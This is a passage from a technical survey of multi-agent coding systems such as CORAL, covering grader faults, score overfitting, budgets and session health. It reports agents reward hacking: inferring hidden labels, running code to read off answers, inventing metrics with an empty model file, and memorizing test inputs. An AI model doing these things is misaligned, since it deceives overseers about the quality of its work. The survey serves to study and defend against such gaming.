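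Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found clearer evidence of self-preference in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They fine-tuned models to be better or worse at recognizing their own writing, and the models that recognized it better also favored it more strongly. Both studies tested older models on short texts, so their figures are weak evidence of how strongly a current coding agent favors its own work. Li and colleagues found that newer models still make errors as judges when they decide which claims to admit to shared memory.

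CORAL's rubric judges are open to the objection that the judge may have the same blind spots as the agent. Both can be Claude Code running the same model, and a fresh context removes the agent's arguments but not what the model got wrong in training. Suppose an agent misses 20% of the faults in its work when it checks it, and a separate judge also misses 20%. If *p* is this rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share of faults that both miss is

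p² + ρp(1 − p).

If their errors are independent (ρ = 0), both miss the same 4% of cases. That rises to 12% at a correlation of 0.5, and to the full 20% if their blind spots are identical, in which case the judge catches nothing extra.

One remedy is to use a different model as the judge. In Harbor, an operator can do this for a single run without editing the rubric. A different model should reduce self-preference, but it won't make the two models' errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

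Executable tests are better where they are possible, because code that calculates the wrong result fails the test no matter how convincing a model finds it. But if the same model writes both the code and the test, both can contain the same mistake. For instance, an agent that misunderstands a legal deadline may write a program that calculates the wrong date and a test that accepts it. The person who sets the task should therefore supply at least some of the expected results.

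People can also check a random sample of the work the judge accepts. If a fraction *e* of that work should have been rejected, a sample of *n* pieces contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a sample of 20, a reviewer who recognizes every error has an 88% chance of finding at least one if the error rate is 10%, but only an 18% chance if it is 1%. Reviewers should also read the highest-scoring attempts separately, because other agents will copy them and the judge is most likely to have overrated them.

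## How agents game a score without touching the grader

A grader can be out of the agents' reach and still produce misleading scores. Its scoring rule may give points for work that doesn't accomplish the task. Even with a correct rule, every score reveals a little about the hidden test, so agents that submit often enough can fit that particular test without getting better at the task.

### Faults in the scoring rule

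CORAL's five systems tasks use graders from SkyDiscover, an open-source collection. Qu and colleagues found faults in four of the five. Three of these faults could have raised the score of a bad solution.

The grader for transaction scheduling calculates

score = 1,000,000 / (1 + *M*),

where *M* is the total makespan, the time the schedule needs. The original grader used the formula whether or not the schedule kept the order that some transactions require. Suppose a program ignores the order and runs far more transactions side by side, which reduces *M* to 99.

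| Schedule | Total makespan | Score before the fix | Score after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best | 229 | 4,348 | 4,348 |
| One CORAL agent | 218 | 4,566 | 4,566 |
| Invalid schedule (invented example) | 99 | 10,000 | 0 |

Before the fix, the useless schedule would have scored more than twice as much as any valid one in the table.

The grader for placing models on graphics processors skipped every test case on which a program crashed or ran out of time. Suppose a program's load imbalance, where lower is better, is 2, 2 and 3 on three easy cases and 9 on each of two hard ones, for an average of 5. If the program crashes on both hard cases, its average drops to 2.33, which makes it look about twice as good. Qu and colleagues now count each failure as an imbalance of 1,000,000, which raises the average in this example to about 400,000.

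The third fault was in a task involving models made up of many specialized subnetworks, called experts. A program must spread copies of the experts over the hardware so that no part gets too much work. The grader ignored any expert that had no copies, so a program could improve its balance score by leaving out the busiest expert. The corrected grader assigns the missing expert's entire load to one slot, which is the worst possible arrangement.

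Programs often crash on difficult inputs by accident, so an agent could have benefited from the old placement grader's fault without knowing about it. A separate account or a remote server would not have prevented this, because the grader was working as written.

CORAL has a command that runs the grader on the starting program before any agents start. This shows whether the grader works at all, but a valid starting program won't trigger faults like these. Task authors can also write a few deliberately bad submissions and check that each gets the worst score. A submission that crashes on hard cases, one that breaks the order of transactions and one that leaves out an expert would have exposed all three faults.

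All the systems in Qu and colleagues' comparison used the same graders, so the graders' faults don't explain CORAL's lead over the others. But the "previous best" scores come from earlier work, and any that depended on a faulty grader aren't strictly comparable.

### Luck among many submissions

A score on a sample of test items is only an estimate of how good a solution is. Suppose a team submits *N* equally good candidates, and each score differs from the true value by independent random noise with standard deviation *σ*. The team keeps the candidate with the best score, which is probably one that was lucky. On average, its score exceeds the truth by at most about

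σ√(2 ln N).

The proof is short. Let *X*₁ to *X*ₙ, with *n* = *N*, be the noise in each score. If the noise is normal, then for any λ > 0

exp(λ E[max Xᵢ]) ≤ E[exp(λ max Xᵢ)] ≤ Σ E[exp(λXᵢ)] = N exp(λ²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms gives E[max *X*ᵢ] ≤ (ln *N*)/λ + λσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln *N*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln *N*). The same bound holds for the share of correct answers on yes-or-no items when every candidate guesses.

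With 1,000 such items and candidates that are right half the time, σ = √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.58 percentage points. CORAL's four agents made 596 submissions on the tree-walking program. If they had made as many on this test, the bound would be 1.58 × 3.57 ≈ 5.7 points, so a candidate that knows nothing could appear to score almost 56%. (The exact average for normal noise is about 4.9 points.)

| Submissions | Bound with 1,000 test items | Bound with 10,000 test items |
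|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 56 | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 596 | 5.7 points | 1.8 points |

Making the test larger helps much more than limiting submissions. Cutting submissions by 90% lowers the bound by only about a fifth, whereas using ten times as many test items lowers it by two thirds.

None of this applies to the tree-walking program's actual score. The simulated processor takes the same number of cycles every time it runs the same program, so σ is zero. If the best of 596 attempts takes 1,103 cycles, it will take 1,103 again when rerun. The team also wants to reduce the cycle count itself, not something the count estimates.

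Running times vary on real hardware, so the team should time the winner again. Repeated measurements average out this variation and random differences in a language model's ratings. They can't remove luck in the choice of test items, because each measurement uses the same items. They are also pointless for a deterministic grader. The original grader for balancing experts averaged three runs of the same calculation, and Qu and colleagues replaced them with one.

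### Learning from the scores

The bound assumes that the candidates don't depend on earlier scores. Agents do use earlier scores to decide what to submit next, which can make the bias much larger. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows this with a participant who knows nothing about the task and submits random answers to *n* yes-or-no items. About half of these submissions score slightly above 50% by luck. The participant then takes the majority vote of those submissions on every item, and their small advantages over chance add up.

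After *k* submissions, the gain is on the order of √(*k*/*n*), while the gain from luck alone grows only as √((ln *k*)/*n*). By a normal approximation, a vote built from 596 random submissions would score about 67% on a 1,000-item test, but it would still be right only half the time on new items. Rounding the scores doesn't prevent this, because Blum and Hardt's proof holds even if the server rounds them to the nearest 3 points on a test of this size.

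Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder mechanism*, publishes a new score only when it is clearly better than the last published one. They designed it for competitions such as those on the website Kaggle, and they state it in terms of *loss*, an error rate for which lower is better. The organizer chooses a step size η and does the following for each submission:

1. Calculate its loss on the hidden test.
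2. If the loss is lower than the published best by more than η, round it to a multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, return the old best again.

Suppose η is 0.01 and the published best is 0.40. Submissions with losses of 0.395 and 0.60 both get the answer 0.40, while one with a loss of 0.372 gets 0.37. Because the loss lies between 0 and 1, the published best can change only about 1/η times. Every other answer repeats the current best, so the participant can learn little about the hidden test.

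For a suitable η, the published best differs from the true best by at most the order of (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), with high probability. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(ln *k*/*n*). The upper bound requires the test items to be independent random draws from the population of interest and the loss to have a fixed range. It covers only the best result so far, not the score of every submission, but it allows any strategy and any number of submissions.

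For small tests the guarantee is too weak to be useful. With 1,000 items and 596 submissions, the expression is about 0.24, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem leaves open. The practical case for the Ladder depends more on experiments. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step size from the item-by-item differences between a submission and the previous best. With 4,000 hidden labels, the majority-vote attack increasingly inflated scores on an ordinary leaderboard, but on the Ladder it gained no more than luck would explain. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. That competition had seen little overfitting, so the result shows only that the Ladder does little harm.

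If each agent in a team has its own Ladder and shares what it learns, the team resembles a participant with several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An operator can avoid this increase by using one Ladder for the whole team. CORAL instead shows every agent the exact score and feedback for every attempt.

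Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) take a different approach, the *reusable holdout*, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The agents can use a training set freely, but the operator hides a second set, the holdout. When an agent asks how accurate its model is, an algorithm called Thresholdout compares the model's accuracy on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, Thresholdout returns the training accuracy, which the agent could have calculated itself. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy, also with noise added, and subtracts one from a budget *B*. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering.

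Suppose the threshold is 4 points and a model is 80% accurate on the training set. If it is 78% accurate on the holdout, the agent sees 80%. If it is only 70% accurate on the holdout, the agent sees a figure near 70%, and the team uses up one unit of its budget.

With probability at least 1 − β, all the answers to *m* questions are within τ of the truth until the budget runs out, provided that the number of holdout items is at least on the order of

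(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The guarantee depends only logarithmically on the number of questions, so agents can ask very many if few of them reveal overfitting. This guarantee, too, requires test items drawn independently and at random from the relevant population.

Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples with random labels, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. An ordinary procedure used the holdout both to choose 500 variables and to test the finished model, and it reported over 63% accuracy. Thresholdout prevented this error. It also let the procedure find a good model in a second experiment, where 20 variables were related to the labels. Both experiments used weaker settings than the proof requires.

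Both methods would be a poor choice for the tree-walking program, because its score has no sampling error to guard against and a coarse Ladder could hide useful gains such as the six cycles that agent-1 saved. Neither method can repair a faulty rule. If a grader gives points for invalid schedules, a more accurate estimate of the score will still include those points.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

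Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (14 April 2026) reports both kinds of gaming in a team much like CORAL's. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked on an open problem in *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. They looked for ways to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one, a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

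The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong one was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models. In the main task, they had to predict which of two chat replies was better. The measure of success was the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which can be written as

PGR = (A − A_weak) / (A_strong − A_weak).

Here *A* is the strong model's accuracy after training with the new method, *A*_weak is the weak teacher's accuracy, and *A*_strong is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If these are 75%, 60% and 80%, the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means no improvement over the teacher, and 1 means the method does as well as training on correct labels.

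*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the setup. Each agent had its own sandbox, and the agents shared findings through a forum and code through a storage system. The developers removed the correct labels from the sandboxes. An agent could send predictions to a remote server as often as it liked, and the server returned a PGR each time. The developers also kept important logs outside the sandboxes so that agents couldn't delete them by accident.

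Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, after a combined 800 hours of work. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or roughly $22 per agent-hour. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score.

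The comparison is unequal because the people tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and check them against the test set without limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that these checks effectively turned the test set into a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods. Some of the 0.97 may therefore be due to selection bias.

Tests on other data are better evidence. The developers applied two of the agents' methods to checking mathematical answers and computer code, changing only the methods' numerical settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. So at least one of the agents' methods worked beyond the chat data.

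When the developers tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats the description. But Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that had reached 0.78 on the chat data, not the one that reached 0.97. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the best method. The developers suspect that they didn't get a clear enough signal from the larger model, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

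The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the developers had predicted:

- They found shortcuts in the data. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so a method could do well without using the weak teacher at all. In coding, agents could group the solutions by the model that had probably written them and learn which groups were more often right.
- They tried many random starting values for training, kept the luckiest result and used that model to train the next one.
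- They used the scoring server's answers to work out some of the hidden test labels.
- On the coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off the correct labels, which bypassed both models.

The server kept the labels out of the sandboxes, but its exact scores still revealed some of them. The agents didn't need the server to run the code, because they had legitimate tools that could answer the question directly. After fixes to the environment, the agents found new tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries, so they don't account for the 0.97. The developers also ran the main search on the chat data, where they had found fewer ways to cheat, and kept mathematics and code for testing.

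Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, agents budgeted their submissions and used the same hacks. This is partly because the bound on how much luck can raise a score is still 60% as high with ten submissions as with 596. It is also because an agent can find a shortcut in the data or run a program without submitting anything.

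### How often agents game their scores

Evaluations from 2026 give very different rates, largely because they define gaming differently. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on office-like computing tasks, such as searching logs and building data pipelines. Each task had an honest solution and a tempting shortcut. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but relied much less on reinforcement learning afterwards. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for scoring well, so it is a plausible cause of the gap between the two, although their later training also differed in other ways.

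In one run, an agent had to train a model and report three measures of its quality. The automatic checker confirmed only that the report contained three numbers and that a model file existed. The agent passed by inventing plausible numbers and submitting an empty file. Recalculating the results on hidden data exposed the fraud.

Thaman's rates also include agents that read files meant only for the grader or altered its code, which evaluator separation should prevent. Simple changes to the environment, such as hiding the grader's files from the agents, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without lowering the success rate. Every model in the study came out before 2026, and each attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks. A rate of 0% in a sample this small doesn't show that a model never cheats, and models with rates close to zero on the standard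 tasks cheated more on harder versions.

Large programming projects produce much higher figures. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 projects, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, and the researchers kept back other tests that combined those features. For a database, a visible test might check only sorting or only joining two tables, while a hidden one used both in a single query. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as

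Δ = s_val − s_test,

the share of visible tests a program passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes.

Almost all agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code still had an average gap of 43 to 48 percentage points under three search methods. The largest gap was 21 points among projects whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. More search didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse as the search went on. With OpenAI's Codex, the largest gap came from the method that always kept the program with the best visible score. Many agent teams use the same rule to choose what to build on.

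Δ is a good measure of how much the visible score exaggerates quality. Zhao and colleagues argue that the specification required features to work together, so a program that fails the hidden tests hasn't met it. But Δ is a poor estimate of how often agents game a test on purpose. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorized test inputs, but a gap of 45 points doesn't mean that agents cheated on 45% of the work, because an honest agent can also build two features that work separately and fail together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which could simply reflect less skill at making complex programs work.

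### Comparing the remedies

The faults, lucky scores and shortcuts described above need different remedies.

| Remedy | Faulty scoring rule | Overfitting to repeated scores | Shortcut in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity checks | Catch the violations their author thought of | No effect | Little effect |
| Coarser feedback | No effect | Reduces it | No effect |
| Fresh final test | Misses the fault if it uses the same rule | Removes the bias if the team uses it once | Helps if the data come from a different source |
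| Audit of winning solutions | Often finds it | Can find repeated selection of lucky runs | Often finds it |

Validity checks are cheap, and they have to run on every attempt because agents build on whatever scores well.

Coarser feedback has a bigger downside, because agents learn from failures as well as successes. CORAL's agents write notes about why a change lowered a score, but a Ladder would return the same result for a small drop as for a large one. Coarser feedback makes sense mainly when the test is small, noisy and expensive to replace.

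A fresh final test leaves the agents' feedback unchanged during the run. On 1,000 new yes-or-no items, a single candidate's score has a standard error of at most about 1.6 points and no selection bias. The team should choose its finalist beforehand, because testing five equally good candidates and reporting the best score reintroduces a bias of up to 2.8 points. The new items should also differ in kind from the old ones. In Anthropic's experiment, methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also worked on the harder test questions the developers had set aside, so they would have scored well on a fresh sample of the same kind too.

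An audit can look for such patterns directly with a second evaluator, as *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) does. In its experiments, models learn to write programs using rewards from a deliberately leaky evaluator, and a strict evaluator checks the same programs. The difference between the two pass rates shows how much of the apparent success is false. The strict evaluator's results have to stay out of the reward, or the models could learn to game that evaluator too.

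A person should also read the winning solution and the record of how the agents found it. Anthropic recommends that people inspect both results and methods. The code may show that a solution memorizes answers, and the record that the agents tried fifty random starting values and reported only one. For CORAL's transaction task, the operator could check every schedule for validity during the run, then test the winning program on new sets of transactions and read its code. The new sets would reveal a program that works only on the original transactions, and the code might reveal a loophole that the validity check missed.

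## How runs are kept within budget and sessions kept healthy

Even with a sound grader, a team of agents can spend far more than its operator planned or lose most of a night to a frozen session. Resource limits address overspending, and health management addresses frozen sessions. In CORAL, the manager manages the health of the agents' sessions, but most of the resource limits cover only one evaluation or one session at a time.

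### Six limits and what enforces them

An operator can limit an agent's time, turns, tokens, spending, memory and number of processes. A *turn* is one pass through the agent's loop, in which the model replies and usually calls a tool. A *token* is a short piece of text, the unit model providers charge by.

| Resource | What usually enforces the limit | What the limit can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A timer in the supervising program | Other processes that the timed one started |
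| Turns | A counter in the agent software | A slow tool call, which counts as one turn |
| Tokens | A gateway for model calls, or the provider | Calls made with a different key |
| Money | The gateway, or the provider's billing system | Charges that arrive late; the cost of machines |
| Memory | The operating system's kernel | Memory on other machines |
| Processes | The kernel | A single process that uses a great deal |

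On Linux, an operator can put an agent's processes in a *control group*, or cgroup, and limit the group's total resource use. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two memory thresholds for a cgroup. Above the soft threshold, the kernel slows the group down and tries to reclaim memory. Above the hard one, it ends processes. The operator can also freeze a group or end every process in it, including any that start during the shutdown. Ending the whole group also stops child processes, which a simple time limit may leave running when it ends their parent.

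A gateway that gives each agent its own key, such as the one in CORAL's documentation, can enforce a budget by counting tokens without the agent's help and refusing further calls. Telling an agent to spend less than $50 doesn't guarantee that it will, because it can overlook the instruction or miscount.

Agents need to know their limits to plan. In Qu and colleagues' published settings for the Erdős task, the advice to agents gives the evaluation time limit as 1,100 seconds, but the grader is set to 600. An agent that followed the advice could submit a program that needs 15 minutes, and CORAL would stop it after 10 minutes without giving it a score.

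### Why a limit on each unit doesn't limit the run

On the tree-walking program, CORAL limits each evaluation to 600 seconds. Four agents made 596 evaluations, so the limit allowed about 99 hours of grading in total, or almost 25 hours with four graders running at once. The agents reached their best result in about 4.5 hours because the grader usually finishes long before the limit. The time limit also does not cap the number of evaluations.

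The limit on turns has the same weakness. Each agent in Qu and colleagues' experiments could take 200 turns per session, but the manager restarts an agent that has used them up, just as it restarts one that has crashed. After *R* restarts, an agent can have taken 200(1 + *R*) turns, and a run can contain any number of sessions.

If each unit of work can use at most *c* of the budget and there are *n* units, the run can use up to *nc*. The per-unit limit can catch a single program that never finishes, but it bounds the total only if *n* is also limited.

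In their experiments, the developers limited runs on the eleven standard tasks to three hours. They ended runs on the two harder tasks after 100 evaluations or two hours without improvement, whichever came first. The second rule saves money once a team has run out of ideas, but it doesn't cap the total time, because every improvement restarts the clock. A run with 54 improvements, as on the tree-walking program, has 55 waiting periods of up to two hours each, so it could last up to 110 hours. The task settings that Qu and colleagues list include a time limit for grading and a turn limit for agents, but no limit on total time, tokens or money.

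Turns are also a poor measure of tokens. At each turn, the model normally reads its whole context again. If every turn adds *a* tokens, a session of *T* turns reads

a(1 + 2 + … + T) = aT(T + 1)/2

tokens. With *a* = 1,000, one session of 200 turns reads about 20 million tokens, while four fresh sessions of 50 turns read about 5 million between them. Providers charge less for context that they have stored from the previous turn, which narrows the difference in price.

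### What a budget for the whole run must count

A run-level budget has to cover every unit of work, whichever program or agent started it. For a CORAL run, that means:

- every session of every agent, including sessions after a restart and any helper agents that they start;
- every evaluation, including calls to a language model that acts as a judge;
- the replies to heartbeat prompts, and any model calls that summarize a long context;
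- the machines, which cost money even while the agents wait.

It must also count work in progress. Suppose the budget is $200, the team has spent $195, and each model call can cost up to $4. If four agents check the balance at the same moment, each sees enough money for its own call, and the total can reach $211. The gateway can prevent this by reserving the maximum cost of a call before it starts. With *S* already spent, *R* reserved for calls in progress, and a new call that can cost at most *c*, the gateway allows the call only if

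S + R + c ≤ B,

where *B* is the budget. The first agent's call then brings the total to $199, and the other three have to wait. When the call ends, the gateway replaces the reservation with the actual cost. It can calculate *c* in advance from the length of the context and a cap on the length of the reply.

The evaluation count needs the same protection as the grader. CORAL keeps it in the public part of the run's folder, which is acceptable for timing prompts, but an agent that can edit the count could extend its own budget. The operator should also reserve some money and time for the end of the run, when the manager saves the sessions and the grader tests the finalist on fresh data.

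### Memory for many agents

Memory is harder to budget than money because agents need it in short bursts. Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on software tasks 144 times, using two models. The agent software used about 185 MB. Tests and installations raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, typically for only a second or two. In the most extreme case, a task averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times as much.

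Setting a fixed memory limit at peak usage wastes more than 90% of that memory most of the time. If the limit is near the average, the kernel kills processes during ordinary tests, and if it kills the agent's own process, the unsaved context is lost. Past runs also don't predict future ones well. Three runs of the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose setting limits for each tool call instead of each container, and letting the agent declare roughly what a call will need.

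*TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) separates the agent from its sandbox by keeping the conversation and the record of completed steps in a controller outside the sandbox. It can therefore delete the sandbox to free memory while the agent waits for the model, then build a new one for the next command.

Before a command starts, TenonAgent predicts its average and peak memory use and decides whether there is room. It charges the command

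(1 − α) × average + α × peak,

where α is the memory already charged to running commands, divided by a set capacity, with a maximum of 1. Suppose a command should need 300 MB on average and 1,200 MB at its peak, and the capacity is 6 GB. TenonAgent charges it 300 MB on an idle machine, 750 MB when commands have taken up half the capacity, and 1,200 MB when they have taken up all of it. The rule assumes that peaks rarely coincide while there is room to spare, and becomes more cautious as the room runs out.

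The predictions miss about one in six of the commands that need more than a gigabyte, so TenonAgent also measures memory use every tenth of a second while commands run. If memory runs short, it withholds processor time from some of the sandboxes whose memory use is growing. This doesn't free any memory, but it keeps those sandboxes from taking more.

Between commands, TenonAgent deletes the idle sandbox only if it can rebuild the sandbox from saved files. It keeps the sandbox if the next command depends on something still running, such as a background server. In live runs, it could safely delete the sandbox during 93% of the pauses between commands in software tasks and during all of them in scientific data tasks.

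Zhang and colleagues removed one part at a time and ran the same batch of work with 8 GB of memory.

| Version | Time for the batch | Out-of-memory failures |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 1,276 s | 0 |
| No check before a command starts | 1,489 s | 1 |
| No control of growth during a command | 1,841 s | 3 |
| Idle sandboxes always stay | 1,845 s | 2 |
| Prediction from the type of command alone | 2,441 s | 0 |

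The slowest version had no memory failures because it overestimated how much memory commands would need and ran too few at once. Evaluating a memory manager therefore requires looking at running time as well as failure rate.

On a machine with 8 GB of memory, the complete system finished one batch of scientific tasks in 7.9 minutes, compared with 43.4 minutes without any management. On another workload with 16 GB, it took 9.3 minutes, compared with 9.6 without management. The system helps almost only when memory is scarce, so a CORAL team of four agents on a well-equipped machine would gain little.

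Zhang and colleagues also report finishing up to 37 times as fast as AgentCgroup, but I would not judge the older design by that figure.

Tasks classed as light had a soft memory limit of 400 MB, but Zheng and colleagues had found that one in twenty test commands can raise memory use by more than 500 MB. Under such a limit, some ordinary tests run extremely slowly.

### Scheduling and stuck turns

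Agents also compete for model calls and for slots in systems that run only a few agents at once. *AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applied methods from operating systems to this problem, such as giving each request a short slice of time in turn. The system could save a half-finished reply and continue it later, and it ran agents up to 2.1 times as fast.

In *AgentRM*, Jianshu She (2026) takes the same approach after reviewing more than 40,000 problem reports from six agent frameworks. Several examples come from OpenClaw, where background tasks once blocked a user's message for over six hours, and helper agents that had finished their work kept their slots for more than 11 minutes. In another case, a runaway loop of heartbeat health checks made so many model calls that it used up the provider's rate limit and stopped every agent in the system.

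AgentRM sorts work into three queues, for users' messages, helper agents and background tasks. It lowers the priority of long tasks and periodically raises the priority of waiting ones, so that none waits forever. Every five seconds, it looks for turns that have hung for more than 30 seconds and retries or ends them. The table compares AgentRM with a first-come, first-served queue in two simulated workloads.

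| Measure | 10% of turns hang: simple queue | 10% hang: AgentRM | 30% hang: simple queue | 30% hang: AgentRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay that 95% of turns stay within | 640 s | 323 s | 563 s | 78 s |
| Turns completed per minute | 14.6 | 24.5 | 4.1 | 11.0 |
| Stuck turns left | 29 | 7 | 20 | 5 |

The paper's abstract is more favorable than these results. It reports 0 stuck turns, down from 29, but 7 remained in the workload that produced the 29. The 86% cut in delay and 168% rise in throughput it reports come from the workload with 30% hangs. In the busier workload on the left, delay fell by 50% and throughput rose by 68%, and 269 of the 280 turns still took more than 30 seconds. During a short burst of requests, AgentRM was no better than simpler methods.

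The simulation also assumes that retrying a hung turn has a 50% chance of success, which largely determines how many hung turns recover. Its hangs are built in, whereas a real manager can see only that an agent has been quiet for a while.

### Four health failures

A session can fail in four ways, and each has its own signal.

| Failure | Signal | Is the process running? | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
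| Crash | The process has ended | No | Restart it, from a saved session if possible |
| Hang | No output or tool activity for longer than the current step should take | Yes | Interrupt it, then restart it |
| Stall | New attempts, but no better score | Yes | Suggest another approach, or stop |
| Drift | Work that no longer serves the task well, whatever the score | Yes | Correct the agent or start a fresh session |

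The operating system reports a crash at once, but a manager has to infer a hang from a lack of output and a stall from the record of scores. Drift is the hardest to detect automatically, because the manager would have to judge the work itself. For example, an agent has drifted if it spends hours reorganizing notes or keeps making single-cycle improvements to a dead-end method.

Repetition is too common to be a useful warning sign on its own. Zheng and colleagues defined a retry loop as an agent running the same test command at least three times in a row, and found such loops in 85% of the tasks with one model and 97% with the other. The longest had 56 repetitions. Restarting every agent after three repetitions would interrupt almost every task, including those where the agent was fixing bugs one by one. A more useful warning sign would be the same command run on the same code with the same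 result.

### How long to wait before a restart

The simplest liveness check uses the operating system to test whether a process exists, which detects crashes but not hangs. A stronger check requires the program to answer a message or send a regular signal. This can still miss a hang, because one part of a program may keep sending the signal after another part has hung. A progress check looks for recent signs of actual work, such as new lines in the agent's log.

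For a progress check, the operator has to choose how long an agent may stay quiet. A short limit detects hangs quickly but interrupts agents that are waiting for a slow test. Suppose an agent has *m* quiet periods an hour, with an average length of μ seconds and an exponential distribution. It really hangs *h* times an hour, and each false alarm wastes *c* seconds of work. With a limit of τ seconds, the expected loss per hour is roughly

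L(τ) = hτ + mc·exp(−τ/μ).

The first term is the time lost before the manager notices a real hang, and the second is the cost of false alarms. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best limit,

τ* = μ ln(mc/(hμ)).

If a session goes quiet 60 times an hour for an average of 20 seconds, hangs once in ten hours, and loses five minutes of work to each false alarm, the best limit on quiet time is 20 × ln 9,000 ≈ 182 seconds.

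| Limit | False alarms per hour | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 13.4 | 67 minutes |
| 182 seconds | 0.007 | 20 seconds |
| 600 seconds | Almost none | 60 seconds |

With the 30-second limit, the agent would lose more time than it has. A limit three times too long wastes only another 40 seconds an hour, so waiting too long is much safer than waiting too briefly. These numbers are invented, but real agents probably need to wait even longer, because the commands Zheng and colleagues measured varied in running time by a factor of about a thousand.

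The manager can also use different time limits for different tasks. An evaluation that may take 600 seconds has its own timer, so the manager need not suspect a hang until that timer should have gone off. During a small file edit, a minute of silence is already suspicious.

### CORAL's manager

CORAL's manager checks the folder of attempts every five seconds. If an agent's process has ended, the manager detects this within five seconds and restarts the agent with its latest evaluation results. Qu and colleagues don't say whether the restarted agent also recovers its earlier context.

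The CORAL paper describes no test for hung agents. A hung agent's process still exists, so nothing triggers the manager to restart it. Heartbeat prompts don't reach it either, because all three built-in prompts depend on new evaluations and a hung agent submits nothing. The general design allows triggers based on elapsed time, which would help with this. CORAL's dashboard checks every two seconds whether the agents' logs have grown, so a person watching it could spot the problem, and the manager could use the same signal.

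Automatic restarts need a limit of their own. If a wrong setting makes an agent crash immediately, a manager that restarts it every five seconds will do so 720 times an hour. A common remedy is to double the wait after each failure and give up after a set number of restarts. With waits of 5, 10, 20 seconds and so on, ten restarts take about 85 minutes, which gives a temporary fault time to clear. Qu and colleagues mention neither a growing wait nor a maximum number of restarts.

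To stop a run, CORAL sends each agent up to three signals in order. SIGINT interrupts the agent software so it can save its session. SIGTERM requests that the process end. SIGKILL makes the kernel end the process immediately, and the process can't block it. This order gives a healthy agent time to save its work while ensuring that a hung one also stops. But each signal goes to a particular process, so a background job that the agent started may survive. Ending the whole control group or container is more reliable.

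CORAL's stop command finds a run's processes using a list of process IDs in the public part of the run's folder. If an agent changed that list, the command could miss a process. If the stop has to work, the operator should keep the list elsewhere or stop the container from outside.

When CORAL shuts down, it saves the identifier of each session. When the operator resumes the run, the manager checks whether those sessions still exist on the machine and, if so, continues them with their old context. If they don't, for example because the run has moved to another computer, each agent starts afresh with a short briefing that contains the number of attempts, the best score and an instruction to look at the leaderboard. The agent loses its old context but can still use everything in the shared memory.

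The manager can also fail, and its agents might then keep running with nothing to restart, prompt or stop them. A second program outside the run can monitor the manager, or the gateway can refuse model calls unless the manager renews permission every few minutes.

### The three heartbeat prompts

CORAL's heartbeat prompts are meant to address stalls and drift, when the process is running but the work isn't going well. When a prompt is due, the manager interrupts the agent so that it saves its session. The manager then resumes that session with the latest score and the prompt added, so the agent keeps its context.

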